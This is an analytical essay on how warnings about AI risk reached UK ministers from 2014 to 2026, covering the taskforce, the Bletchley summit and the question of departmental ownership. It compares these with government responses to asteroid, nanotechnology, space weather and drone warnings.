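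The deepest disagreement is whether "AI risk" is one risk or several. In February 2026 Narayan told the human rights committee that the government could regulate better when people talked about specific harms. On that view, child safety belongs with online safety, bias with the equality regulator and cyber attacks with the cyber security centre, and AI no more needs a single home than electricity does. The government's spending follows this pattern. The October 2026 package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included £165 million for biosecurity and £10 million a year to study AI's effect on jobs, and there was separate money for detecting cyber threats and for the AI Security Institute.

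Onwurah and the human rights committee think the technology creates problems that cannot be seen from within any one sector. Loss of control is the clearest example, because a fault in one model could cause failures in a hospital, a bank and a power station in the same week. Bias in recruitment is a weak example, since an employment specialist may understand the harm better than an AI specialist. The government could consistently leave most AI harms to existing regulators and give the most powerful models a single home, which is roughly what Labour promised in 2024. Officials would then have to decide which of the two should handle each new danger, and someone would have to be responsible for that decision.

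## How warnings about AI reached UK ministers, 2014 to 2023

In 2014 the British government published a warning that AI might one day threaten human survival, nine years before ministers set up a body to deal with such dangers. The warning appeared in *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), part of the evidence for that year's annual report by the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Sir Mark Walport. The paper discussed dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. At that time Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord asked for much less than the AI Risk Unit that Ord later proposed for BEIS.

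Beckstead and Ord described a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, of whom 29 had replied. The median estimates were a 50% chance that machines would do most jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2050, and an 8% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity. Beckstead and Ord told readers not to take these figures at face value, because so few people had answered and building AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting their effects. They also reported that about 20 leading researchers had met in 2009 and doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale, but had not explained why. Beckstead and Ord concluded that nobody could rule the risk out. They wanted further study, and wanted the government to include long-term AI risk in its horizon-scanning, the routine search for future threats and opportunities.

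Officials could have done this without a new department or a new law. Walport's office was part of the business department of the time and did horizon-scanning itself. But it stated at the front of the volume that the contributors' views were not government policy, and no programme on long-term AI risk followed. The lack of a responsible department is a weak explanation for that, since the request was small and went to people whose job included looking for future dangers. *Unprecedented technological risks* (Beckstead, 2014) blamed market and political circumstances for the neglect of extreme risks. For example, a country that pays to make the whole world safer gets only a small part of the benefit.

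In October 2016 the Commons Science and Technology Committee published a report on robotics and AI. The committee thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field, but it wanted a standing commission, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to study the social, ethical and legal effects of AI. Responsibility for AI lay with the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which was then three months old. The government replied in January 2017 and did not set up the commission, although the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation later did some of the same work.

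Ministers were more interested in growth. In 2017 the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall co-chaired a review of the country's AI strategy. She told the Communications and Digital Select Committee in October 2023 that the review had led to the Office for AI and the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised ministers.

The Lords committee on AI published its main report in April 2018, advising against a general law on AI and proposing a code of ethics. BEIS replied in June, and much of its answer described the new bodies. One recommendation was clearly the responsibility of a different department, the Ministry of Defence. The peers thought the ministry defined autonomous weapons differently from other countries and asked it to change the definition, but it refused.

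By then, warnings about ethics and missed economic opportunities had led to new institutions, but the warning about human survival had not, and neither parliamentary committee had made it a priority. This fits the view that leaders take advice that suits their existing plans, since an ethics centre and an AI office could both help an industry that ministers wanted to expand.

### A sentence in the 2021 strategy

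In the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a DCMS minister accepted the warning against complacency that peers had given in their follow-up report, and noted that the AI Council had given a similar warning in its Roadmap.

Seven months later, the kind of danger Beckstead and Ord had described reached official policy. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published by BEIS, DCMS and the Office for AI on 22 September, said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Such an AI could think across all the subjects people can, but its aims would differ from theirs.

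The government gave the Office for AI the job of coordinating work across departments on assessing long-term AI safety and risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. The government also promised to monitor progress in AI more precisely, and to work with the security agencies on AI as a "top-level security issue". The Office for AI had accepted responsibility for assessing these risks, though not for reducing them, more than a year before DSIT existed.

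Most of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* was about making Britain an "AI superpower". Its seven actions for spreading the benefits of AI included a plan for the health service, research into how quickly firms adopt AI and a list of challenges for industry. Ministers had reason to think that Britain used too little AI. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, also called *National AI Strategy*, 27% of organisations had put AI into their business processes and 33% had no plans to use it.

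The promise to assess long-term risk seems to have produced little expertise at the centre of government. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who took charge of the government's AI taskforce in June 2023, told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that he had found only one researcher with a background in machine learning in DSIT, a special adviser who had dropped out of a PhD to help the secretary of state. Hogarth had a reason to stress how little he inherited, and Dame Muffy Calder, a computer scientist with a role in national security, told the same committee that the security bodies she knew had an advanced approach to AI. But DSIT was the department responsible for AI, and it lacked the staff to do the work assigned to the Office for AI.

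### The AI Council's memo

The next warning came from the government's own advisers and concerned large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The Alan Turing Institute (2023) pointed out to the Lords that researchers had followed these models for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The AI Council wrote to the science minister in December 2022. Hall thought the minister was George Freeman, then in BEIS. She would not disclose what the letter said because it was private, but a Cambridge research group has since published an AI Council draft from that month, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022).

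The draft was mostly about Britain falling behind in AI. The council argued that American and Chinese companies led the field and that Britain should build a "national and sovereign" capability. It also warned that hostile states were probably already using language models to spread disinformation, and that within two to five years such models might find and exploit software flaws or help to identify undercover agents. The draft did not mention people losing control of AI, and its example of recent progress was GPT-3, an older model than the one behind ChatGPT.

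In March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, a class of AI systems that includes large language models. The AI Council welcomed the taskforce in *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), written in April. The council proposed seven jobs for a national capability, including testing models before people use them, encouraging companies to adopt them and protecting national security. It also called the creation of DSIT an opportunity for a more adaptive approach to AI policy.

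The AI Council's minutes (2023) list the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, as attending its meeting on 26 April. One of the council's members was Walport, whose office had published Beckstead and Ord's chapter nine years earlier. DSIT disbanded the council within about two months. Camrose later said that the members' terms had ended and that quarterly meetings were too slow for the subject.

### From white paper to summit

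In 2023 British policy shifted from growing the AI industry to guarding against the risks of its most powerful products. The order of events helps show who caused the change.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Who took the step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | DSIT takes over AI policy from BEIS and DCMS | Rishi Sunak |
| March | The government announces the taskforce on foundation models | Ministers, after the AI Council's memo |
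| 29 March | The government publishes its white paper on AI regulation | DSIT |
| 24 April | The taskforce gets £100 million | Sunak and DSIT |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Sunak |
| 30 May | Researchers and company heads warn of extinction | Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit |
| 7 June | Britain offers to host a summit on AI safety | Sunak |
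| 18 June | Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce | Sunak and DSIT |
| 1 and 2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | Sunak and DSIT |

The department that published the March white paper was still mainly concerned with innovation. Camrose conceded to the Communications and Digital Select Committee that "perhaps the tone, if not the substance" had stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but said the government had since talked much more about safety. Hall called the change the "March pivot". She remembered the white paper coming out just as Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in AI development and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google. But news of Hinton's departure came about a month after the white paper, and the clearest signs of a change in Downing Street came later still.

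After the meeting on 24 May, Downing Street said Sunak and the company heads had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Six days later, all three company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit the following week.

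The taskforce changed too. Hall said it was originally meant to decide whether Britain should develop its own large language models, but had "gone off on safety". The choice of Hogarth is good evidence that the change was deliberate. In April he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". Anyone who mainly wanted the taskforce to build a British rival to ChatGPT would probably not have chosen him.

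### Whom the taskforce answered to

Hogarth told peers that the prime minister had instructed him, "You report to me and the Secretary of State for DSIT." The Covid vaccine taskforce had a similar arrangement, in which BEIS housed the taskforce while its chair reported to Boris Johnson. Hogarth had to satisfy two ministers, but the prime minister could overrule the secretary of state.

DSIT handled the administration. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, went through all of Hogarth's investments with him and agreed which he should sell. Hogarth spent money mainly on researchers in his first eleven weeks, and by September he had ten with expertise in the most advanced AI. He said recruiting them was difficult because companies were offering ten times the pay.

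He said the taskforce's main aim was "state capacity", meaning enough expertise inside government to check the companies' claims about their own models. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. It also included the head of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser.

The summit was more clearly Downing Street's project. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Matt Clifford, an investor in start-ups, said the prime minister had decided in the summer to hold it. Clifford and Jonathan Black, who was on leave from the civil service, were Sunak's two representatives in the preparations, and Clifford said both had been "hauled in from outside". At Bletchley, Sunak chaired a session on security with allied countries, while the technology secretary chaired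 one for all 28 countries.

But DSIT did much of the work on the summit. Hall had heard that the Office for AI had grown and was largely organising it, and Jeremy Silver, who ran a technology agency called Digital Catapult, said that officials had left other projects to help. Clifford said DSIT's AI staff were probably the best qualified civil servants in the world on the international side of AI, though he had worked beside them for ten weeks and admitted to "a tiny bit of bias".

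The countries at Bletchley, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. They also agreed to a report on the state of the science, chaired by Bengio. Nine companies promised to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. None of this was binding, and Clifford told MPs that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow".

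### Why ministers turned to safety

Supporters of making one department responsible for AI risk can claim 2023 as a success. AI policy was divided between BEIS and DCMS for years and did little about catastrophic risk. Sunak then put it in one department, DSIT, and within nine months Britain had a team testing advanced models. AI was a main subject for DSIT's secretary of state, whereas the BEIS secretary of state also had to handle energy bills and industrial strategy.

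DSIT cannot explain why the emphasis changed, because the department existed both before and after the change. It published the white paper in March with one emphasis and set up the institute in November with another. DSIT may explain why the government could act on the new emphasis so quickly. Sunak's interest in technology may have led to both the department and the institute.

ChatGPT explains the timing better. Silver said that after its launch in November 2022, AI dominated every conversation he had. The white paper came out four months after the launch, but Hall said it was written before then, so it fits this explanation. But ChatGPT cannot explain why Britain chose safety testing and a summit, because other governments saw the same product and responded differently. The EU continued with a general law on AI. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that builds AI models, told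 peers that France had put €40 million into open-source development and €500 million into wider innovation.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's personal interest explains more of the British choice. He decided on the summit, appointed outsiders to prepare it, had Hogarth report to him and announced the companies' agreements to share their models. Most of the testimony for this comes from his appointees and from officials who served his government, who had reasons to give him credit. However, Hogarth's reporting line and Sunak's choice of representatives are facts that don't depend on their opinion of him.

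A letter from Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who sat on the AI Council, supports the same conclusion. On 6 June he wrote to Chloe Smith, who was covering the technology secretary's maternity leave, asking her to stay with the white paper's approach and warning against "simplistic narratives around existential threats" (Lawrence, 2023). Sunak announced the safety summit the next day, so one of DSIT's own expert advisers had urged its secretary of state to resist the direction the prime minister was about to take. Lawrence did not speak for DSIT's officials, who might still have agreed with Sunak.

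### Who influenced Sunak

Lizzie Greenhalgh, an official at DSIT, told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that the AI Council, which advised the government, and other experts had helped drive the creation of the taskforce and the decision to hold the summit. She was responding to a suggestion that the council had failed to warn ministers about language models, so she had a reason to emphasise its contribution.

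She was probably right about the taskforce, since the council asked for a national effort in December and the government announced one in March. She was much less convincing about the turn to safety, which two of the council's leading members criticised. Lawrence warned ministers against it beforehand, and Hall said afterwards that the focus was narrow. Hall thought facial recognition, which Britain had still not regulated, mattered more than the dangers of generative AI.

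The company heads are more likely to have influenced that second step. They met Sunak two weeks before he announced the summit and, unlike the AI Council, they were publicly worried about extinction. But the government had already announced the taskforce and its £100 million, so the meeting cannot have caused either. Sunak may also have met them because he was already worried.

Security officials also played a part. Hogarth said that people were giving briefings on potentially serious increases in some national security risks, and that he wanted to deal with those risks first. The government has expert staff working on cyber attacks and biological weapons, which may have made it easier for ministers to take AI seriously. If those briefings reached Sunak before the company heads did, the existing security departments influenced his decision more than DSIT's supporters or critics usually acknowledge.

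In autumn 2023 journalists also examined the links between people around the taskforce and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as a threat to human survival, and its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had paid for a good deal of AI safety research. This funding helps to explain why ministers could find specialists with proposals ready when they wanted them, as Kingdon's theory of policy entrepreneurs would predict. It does not show that a funder or a funded adviser changed Sunak's mind, which would require evidence that he received their advice before June 2023 and followed it.

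### Critics of the advisers

Some critics thought the government's new advisers were too close to the companies they were supposed to check. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, and Clifford ran a business that invested in start-ups. Lawrence told peers that large technology companies wanted to keep their systems closed to competitors, and warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the rules that suit it.

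Hogarth replied that he had taken an unpaid job and sold valuable shares to do it. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, accepted that anyone with his experience would have conflicts, but urged DSIT to publish how it had managed them. Clifford's role was temporary, and he told MPs he was leaving that Friday. Camrose defended the number of large AI companies at Bletchley by saying they were closest to producing the most advanced models.

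It is unclear from the results whether the companies had too much influence. They made voluntary commitments and faced no new law, an outcome that a government under their influence might have offered. But DSIT had already chosen to avoid legislation in March, before Sunak met the company heads. The taskforce also set out to test the companies' models itself, because ministers did not want the companies "marking their own homework", and a company that wanted to be left alone would have preferred no taskforce.

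Others objected that the advisers belonged to one school of thought. Baroness Harding noticed that Hogarth's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and asked how a team of only AI researchers could design good safeguards. Hogarth said he had been in the job for eleven weeks and would appoint more people. He also pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP on the board, who could speak for patients arriving with a diagnosis from ChatGPT. More substantively, he argued that a new organisation that tries to do everything at once tends to do nothing.

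The critics were right about the team Hogarth first assembled, but less so about the institute it became, because by November the government had acted on their criticism. Rumman Chowdhury, who had served on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, had joined the institute's board. At the summit the institute's researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to someone who seemed to be working class. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, said that people had "massively oversold" the division between those worried about present harms and those worried about human survival. But Camrose could not tell peers whether the institute employed any specialists in ethics.

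Some critics had interests of their own. Hall and Lawrence had lost their places on the AI Council, and Brooks's company offered the open models that he wanted the government to support. These interests do not make the critics wrong, just as Hogarth's old investments do not make him wrong about the risks.

### Attention, decision and delivery

The record is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government needs a single AI department before it can pay attention to AI risk. It had no such department when official advisers, philosophers and parliamentary committees sent their warnings, yet ministers or officials read and answered several of them and included the danger in a national strategy in 2021. The warnings did not get sustained attention from the top of government until 2023, when the prime minister met three company heads without needing a department to do so.

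The decisions are harder to judge because there were two. The first was to set up the taskforce. The AI Council asked BEIS to act in December 2022, and the government announced the taskforce about five weeks after creating DSIT. Five weeks is a short time to devise and agree a new body, so officials had probably begun work while responsibility for AI was still divided. If they had, this is evidence against the claim that a decision requires one responsible department. The second decision was to concentrate on safety and hold a summit. Downing Street appears to have led it, but DSIT was responsible for AI by then, so this decision doesn't show whether a responsible department is needed.

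Having a department in charge helped most with carrying out the work. DSIT housed the researchers and held their £100 million budget while the taskforce negotiated what Clifford called "hugely complex" agreements for access to the models. The department was also to provide a small staff for Bengio's report. Its officials secured funding beyond the current budget period. Camrose put the institute's budget at about £65 million a year until the end of the decade, provided it showed its work was worth the money. A team of advisers in Downing Street could not easily have done the same.

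DSIT was slower to deliver anything that required a law. The Commons committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill, but ministers left it out of the King's Speech in November 2023. Mian explained that the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed.

### What would settle the dispute

The AI Council's letter to the science minister and the reply would show whether anyone in BEIS agreed to act before DSIT existed. The official advice to ministers that led to the March announcement of the taskforce would be stronger evidence. If BEIS officials drafted that advice before 7 February, when DSIT was created, the new department cannot explain the taskforce.

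Successive drafts of the taskforce's instructions from March to June 2023 would be the most useful papers for explaining the turn to safety. If testing for extreme risks was already among the taskforce's main jobs in April, the company heads had less influence than their meeting with Sunak on 24 May suggests. If it first appeared in June, the briefing papers and minutes for that meeting would matter a great deal, as would any security assessments Sunak read that spring.

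Testimony would help fill the gaps in the papers. Sunak could say when he first took the danger seriously and whom he had been listening to. Munby could say whether DSIT proposed the summit or heard about it from Downing Street. Advisers could publish the dates of their meetings and the sources of their income. People could then test the claims about outside funders instead of inferring influence from who knew whom. Government records normally go to the National Archives after 20 years, so without an inquiry or an earlier release, historians may have to wait until 2043 for the papers.

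## Asteroids, nanotechnology, space weather and drones: how other expert warnings fared

We can't know how AI policy would have gone if a department had been responsible for it from the start. But experts have warned British governments about other dangers that fitted no department well, and four of these cases are documented well enough to compare: asteroids, nanotechnology, solar storms and drones. For each, this section covers who gave the warning and when, which department was responsible, what the government did and how long it took.

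### Asteroids

In July 1994 pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and threw up fireballs as big as the Earth. Astronomers had warned for years that something similar could happen here, and people now found the idea easier to believe. In Britain a campaign group pressed the government for four years, according to Spaceguard UK's *Task force to report on 'deep impact' asteroid threat* (2000), while the MP Lembit Öpik campaigned separately in Parliament. His grandfather, an astronomer, had estimated how often such objects strike the Earth.

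The campaigners had to overcome ridicule as well as indifference. Lord Tanlaw, who chaired a parliamentary group on astronomy, told the Lords that a "giggle barrier" had delayed serious debate on both sides of the Atlantic (SpaceRef, *The House of Lords on NEOs*, 2001). He credited the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, with getting past it.

In January 2000 Sainsbury asked three people to study the danger: the diplomat Sir Crispin Tickell, the astronomer David Williams and Harry Atkinson, a former chairman of the European Space Agency's council. The Task Force on Potentially Hazardous Near Earth Objects (2000) reported that September. A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's. The task force made 14 recommendations, and the main practical one was a telescope in the southern hemisphere, with a mirror about three metres across, used only to look for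 these objects. Britain would share the cost with other countries, preferably European ones.

The Task Force's twelfth recommendation was that the government make a single department responsible for policy on near-Earth objects. It found that no central body had formal responsibility. The science minister was responsible for the time being, and the Ministry of Defence, which had experience relevant to deflecting an asteroid, had no specific remit. If an impact were coming, nearly every department would have work to do and the Cabinet would have to decide policy. Atkinson and his colleagues therefore wanted ministers to decide beforehand who would be responsible for what. They did not expect the lead department to do everything itself, and they proposed a British centre to coordinate research and advise the government.

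Ministers agreed to a single lead within about five months. In the UK Government's *Government response to the Report of the Task Force* (2001), they made the British National Space Centre responsible for policy and said the Home Office would take over in an emergency. The centre was a partnership of departments and research councils with an interest in civil space, not a department in the usual sense. Two days later, Sainsbury told the Lords that it would "continue" to act as the lead (Hansard, 2001), so the government was partly formalising an existing arrangement.

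No new money came with the title. Foust (2001) wrote in *British government responds to NEO task force report* that the government had promised little immediate, concrete action. When the Lords debated the response in March, Tanlaw asked whether the space centre could hold special funds for the work, which he thought would be better than acting as an "inter-departmental post office". Sainsbury disputed the description, as did Lord Hunt of Chesterton, who had worked with the centre while running a government agency. But Sainsbury also said there were "no extra funds", so work on asteroids would have to compete for funding with the government's other space and astronomy work.

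He had a reason for spending little. According to SpaceRef, he put a person's long-term risk of dying in an impact at about one in 25,000, roughly the same as in a plane crash. But plane crashes happen fairly often and kill relatively few people at a time, whereas a large impact might kill millions and not happen for thousands of years. He said the only confirmed victim in recent history was a dog in North Africa in 1911, which makes it hard to persuade the Treasury to pay for protection.

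In the same debate, Hunt wanted a technical body to keep all the major physical dangers under review together, from asteroids to coastal erosion. Sainsbury replied that these disasters were of different kinds, and that the people who needed coordinating were those who already dealt with space. The question of whether one body should review different dangers together also applies to AI.

Little funding followed. The trade department committed about £460,000 to near-Earth objects between January 2001 and March 2004, according to Hansard's *Near Earth Object Task Force*, or about £140,000 a year. Some of the Task Force's proposals went ahead. About nine months after its first response, the UK Government chose the National Space Science Centre in Leicester to host a public information centre.

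The telescope did not go ahead. In its last detailed update, the UK Government (2005) acknowledged the value of such a telescope but had no plans to build one. British astronomers had helped to track 56 potentially dangerous objects since 2002, using the equivalent of five nights on existing telescopes, worth £25,000. The research council that funded British astronomy said that surveys to protect the Earth were not part of its remit. It awarded telescope time to the best scientific proposals, so anyone who wanted to search for dangerous asteroids had to show that the search also had scientific merit.

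Appointing a lead had not given any one body both responsibility for asteroid policy and the resources to carry it out. The space centre was responsible for the policy but had no telescopes and very little money, while the research council had telescopes and money but was not responsible for protecting the public.

A better-funded lead could not have prevented every disappointment. The Task Force had hoped to search the images from a new British telescope called VISTA, but by 2005 its design had changed to use an infrared camera with a smaller field of view, which made it much less useful for finding asteroids. Planners also dropped an asteroid camera from a European mission to Mercury.

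The government did better at diplomacy. British officials chaired an international workshop on the danger in January 2003 and later a United Nations working group. This work needed little money, and the space centre had officials with the time to do it. But the government gave no number when an MP asked in 2008 how many of the 14 recommendations it had carried out. According to Hansard's *Near Earth Objects Task Force* (2008), the government had decided in 2005 that there was limited value in revisiting them in their original form.

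The work has continued on a modest scale. The UK Government told the United Nations in 2025 that the UK Space Agency, which replaced the space centre in 2010, now receives any warning of a possible impact and passes it on. In January of that year Britain joined the International Asteroid Warning Network, which had existed since 2013 (UK Space Agency, *UK boosts planetary defence capability with IAWN membership*, 2025). But the list of lead departments that the government published in August 2023 does not include asteroid impacts among its natural hazards, which range from drought to earthquakes.

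Something like the telescope the Task Force recommended now exists as well, at the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, an American-led project with British support. Chris Lintott, an Oxford astronomer, told the House of Commons science committee in June 2025 that the observatory should find 70% to 80% of the objects more than 150 metres across within about ten years. He also said that Britain had not usually invested in some of the work needed to study asteroids while they are still in space, and that everyone was relying on the United States for a planned infrared survey. Britain has gained much of the protection it was advised to buy in 2000, but about 25 years later and largely because another country paid for it. Relying on another country worked because a telescope in Chile protects everyone, and would be less likely to work for a danger that each country has to guard against at home.

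### Nanotechnology

In June 2003 Sainsbury commissioned another expert study, on nanotechnology (making and using materials at a scale below about 100 billionths of a metre). The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their report in July 2004, with 21 recommendations (Hansard, 2005).

A familiar substance can behave differently in particles this small. Gold is one of the least reactive elements, for example, but gold nanoparticles speed up chemical reactions, and particles about two billionths of a metre across may be able to bind to DNA. The academies were concerned about manufactured particles that can move freely, like those in some cosmetics, rather than those fixed inside another material. They did not think that most nanotechnology was dangerous. They wanted the government to spend at least £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years studying whether free particles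 harm people or the environment.

The government replied in early 2005, promising an "immediate programme of research" and expecting substantial progress within two years. It also agreed to independent reviews after two and five years, which is the main reason this case is so well documented. The Council for Science and Technology's *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007) was the first review. The council advised the prime minister on science, and its members included Dame Wendy Hall and Mark Walport, who both later sat on the AI Council.

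They found that the research programme did not exist. Over five years the government had spent about £3 million on studying the toxicity of nanomaterials and their effects on health and the environment. That figure includes spending from before the academies reported, but the more recent sums were small too. The environment department, Defra, had a nanotechnology budget of £250,000 for 2006–07. Meanwhile, the trade department was investing £90 million over six years in bringing nanotechnology to market, and the engineering research council was awarding about £40 million a year in grants to advance it.

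The Council for Science and Technology blamed the way the government paid for research, saying that safety "should not depend on whether an academic wins a highly competitive research grant". The government had relied mostly on "responsive mode", in which scientists propose projects and a research council supports the best ones. This is a good way to fund discoveries, but basic tests of whether a particle is poisonous are rarely original enough to win. Work needed for public safety therefore went unfunded, an obstacle the asteroid hunters had also met.

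The engineering research council did fund one part of the safety work in this way. It gave nearly £10 million in grants for methods of measuring nanoparticles, because good scientists wanted to do the work. A task that no department has taken on can still get done if it happens to interest researchers, but a government can't rely on that.

Two groups of officials coordinated the rest. One kept departments in touch, and the reviewers thought it did this well. The other listed research priorities but could not fund any of them. The reviewers therefore wanted a single department or agency with both the responsibility and the power "to allocate funds and instigate action", and a minister to champion the subject. The academies were pleased that the review had endorsed many of their concerns, according to the Royal Society's *Initial response to CST's review of Government's progress on nanotechnologies*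 (2007). In earlier evidence, the Royal Society had urged the government to involve more independent scientists.

Progress was better where someone was already responsible for the work. The Health and Safety Executive, whose job includes protecting workers from dangerous substances, had put substantial resources into studying workers' exposure to nanoparticles. British experts set up and chaired the international committee on standards. The government had also persuaded companies not to release nanoparticles to clean up polluted land until scientists knew more about the effects.

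These successes are evidence that a responsible department matters. But having one may not be enough, because the environment was plainly Defra's subject and it still had only £250,000 to spend. No accident forced ministers to pay attention either. In March 2006 about 100 people in Germany went to hospital after using a spray called Magic-Nano, but investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles.

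The asteroid and nanotechnology cases began under the same science minister within four years of each other, and they went wrong for nearly the same reason. Asteroids had a named lead that lacked money. Nanotechnology had plenty of money, but nobody had the authority to direct enough of it towards safety. Making a department responsible on paper, without a budget for the danger, would have solved neither problem. Anyone who asks the government to make a department responsible for AI risk should probably also ask about its budget.

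### Space weather

In 1989 a storm on the sun blacked out the Canadian province of Quebec. The UK government added severe space weather to the National Risk Register in 2012, so it already accepted the risk when the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on the subject in 2013. The academy described the likely effects on electricity, aviation and satellites, and asked for a board inside government to provide overall leadership.

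The Met Office opened a space weather forecasting centre in October 2014, less than two years after the academy's report, and the business department helped to pay for it. The government never built the asteroid telescope, although both dangers come from space and are rare. One likely reason for the difference is that the Met Office was an obvious choice to forecast space weather. It already employed forecasters around the clock and was used to sending warnings to airlines and power companies, so no new institution was needed. The 1989 blackout probably helped too, since it gave officials a real event to plan for.

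Responsibility was less clear among the departments above the Met Office. On the August 2023 list, three departments divide the response by sector and none has overall charge. Yet a written statement by the prime minister on 17 December 2025 showed that the energy department also held the overall policy on space weather. Starmer (2025) moved these "overarching policy and response responsibilities" to the technology department, DSIT, saying it would be more efficient for one department to manage all the risks from space, including assessment and recovery. The UK Space Agency was due to join DSIT by April 2026. The energy department remained responsible for protecting the energy sector.

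This is close to what advocates of clear ownership want, but it lasted about seven months, until the government abolished DSIT. The July 2026 fact sheet does not mention space, so it is not publicly clear who has had overall responsibility for space weather since then. BIST is the most likely holder because it took over DSIT's science work, but DCMS is also possible because it has telecoms, which depend partly on satellites.

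In June 2026, a month before the reorganisation, the Cabinet Office minister Dame Angela Eagle told MPs that the national risk assessment made lead departments clearly accountable "across all risks" (Hansard's *National Resilience Planning*, 2026). That may well have been true of the classified version, but someone outside government with a new finding about solar storms cannot now look up which department to send it to.

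The uncertainty may do little harm for a while. Starmer said that his transfer would not affect the Met Office's responsibilities, and the government already had a preparedness strategy. It cited that strategy and the risk register in December 2024, when an MP asked the technology secretary about space weather research (UK Parliament, 2024). A forecasting centre with its own staff can keep working while ministers rearrange departments. The weak point is coordination between the grid, the airlines and the satellite operators. Responsibility for that changed hands in December and may have changed hands again in July.

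### Drones

The transport department made the rules on flying drones, and the Home Office dealt with people who might use them for crime or terrorism. In October 2014 a University of Birmingham commission chaired by Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, warned that terrorists could use drones that anyone could buy. Airline pilots worried more about careless hobbyists who might fly one into an aircraft.

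Ministers acted on the pilots' concern first, making it illegal in July 2018 to fly a drone within a kilometre of an airport. But a ban has little effect on someone willing to break it. On the evening of 19 December 2018 Gatwick closed its runway after people reported drones nearby, and further reports disrupted the airport until 21 December. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting some 140,000 passengers. The armed forces had to bring in specialist equipment, and the police never identified a culprit.

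The government moved faster after that. It extended the ban to about five kilometres in March 2019, and the Home Office published a counter-drone strategy in October. Legislation took longer. In November 2017, more than a year before Gatwick, ministers had announced plans to give the police new powers over drones, but Parliament did not approve them until April 2021, after an election and the start of a pandemic.

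After Gatwick, the government did not put drones under one department. In August 2023 it still listed the transport department and the Home Office as joint leads for malicious disruption of air transport and for terrorist attacks on transport in Great Britain. This makes sense because the transport department knows how airports work and the Home Office is responsible for the police. But sharing the lead makes it easier for each department to assume that the other is paying for the equipment.

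The case partly supports both sides of the argument about departments. The crisis produced the burst of activity, as Kingdon would have expected. But the transport department had been working on rules and police powers before it, so ministers did not have to start from nothing.

### The four cases compared

| Danger | Who warned, and when | Who was responsible at the time | What the government did | How long it took |
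|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Astronomers and campaigners from the mid-1990s; the Task Force in September 2000 | The science minister, on an interim basis | Named a lead body, opened an information centre and paid for a little tracking; built no survey telescope | Five months from the Task Force's report to naming a lead |
| Nanotechnology | The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, July 2004 | No single department; several agencies for their own fields | Good work on standards and workplace safety; little research on toxicity | No adequate research programme by March 2007, over two and a half years later |
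| Space weather | The Royal Academy of Engineering, 2013 | Departments for their own sectors, after the risk joined the register in 2012 | Opened a forecasting centre; moved overall policy to DSIT in December 2025 | Under two years to the centre; over twelve to the transfer |
| Drones | A university commission in 2014; airline pilots | Transport department for flying rules; Home Office for crime and terrorism | Banned flights near airports; published a counter-drone strategy; gave the police new powers | Almost four years from the commission's warning to the first ban; five to the strategy |

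The government often granted one request and neglected another on the same subject. It therefore helps to divide these cases by request before placing them on the two-by-two table, which sorts warnings by whether a department was responsible and whether the government acted.

| | The government acted | The government did not act, or did very little |
|---|---|---|
| **A department was responsible** | Forecasting space weather; keeping drones away from airports | The asteroid survey telescope, after February 2001 |
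| **No department was clearly responsible** | Setting up the asteroid Task Force in January 2000 | Research on the toxicity of nanoparticles, up to 2007 |

The telescope is weak evidence against the claim that a responsible department is enough to ensure action, because Sainsbury had a reasonable argument for spending little on such a rare event.

These four cases are almost entirely consistent with the claim that a department is necessary. Only the Task Force contradicts it, and three people writing a report is a small exception. The AI taskforce of 2023 would be a much stronger counterexample if officials did begin work on it before DSIT existed.

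The most modest claim, that having a responsible department makes action more likely, fits the table best. The two warnings that led to lasting practical measures, about space weather and drones, both reached departments that already handled part of the problem. But a solar storm had already blacked out Quebec, and drones soon closed Gatwick, while no asteroid had hit a city and no nanoparticle had caused a known disaster. These events, rather than the departments, might explain the difference in results.

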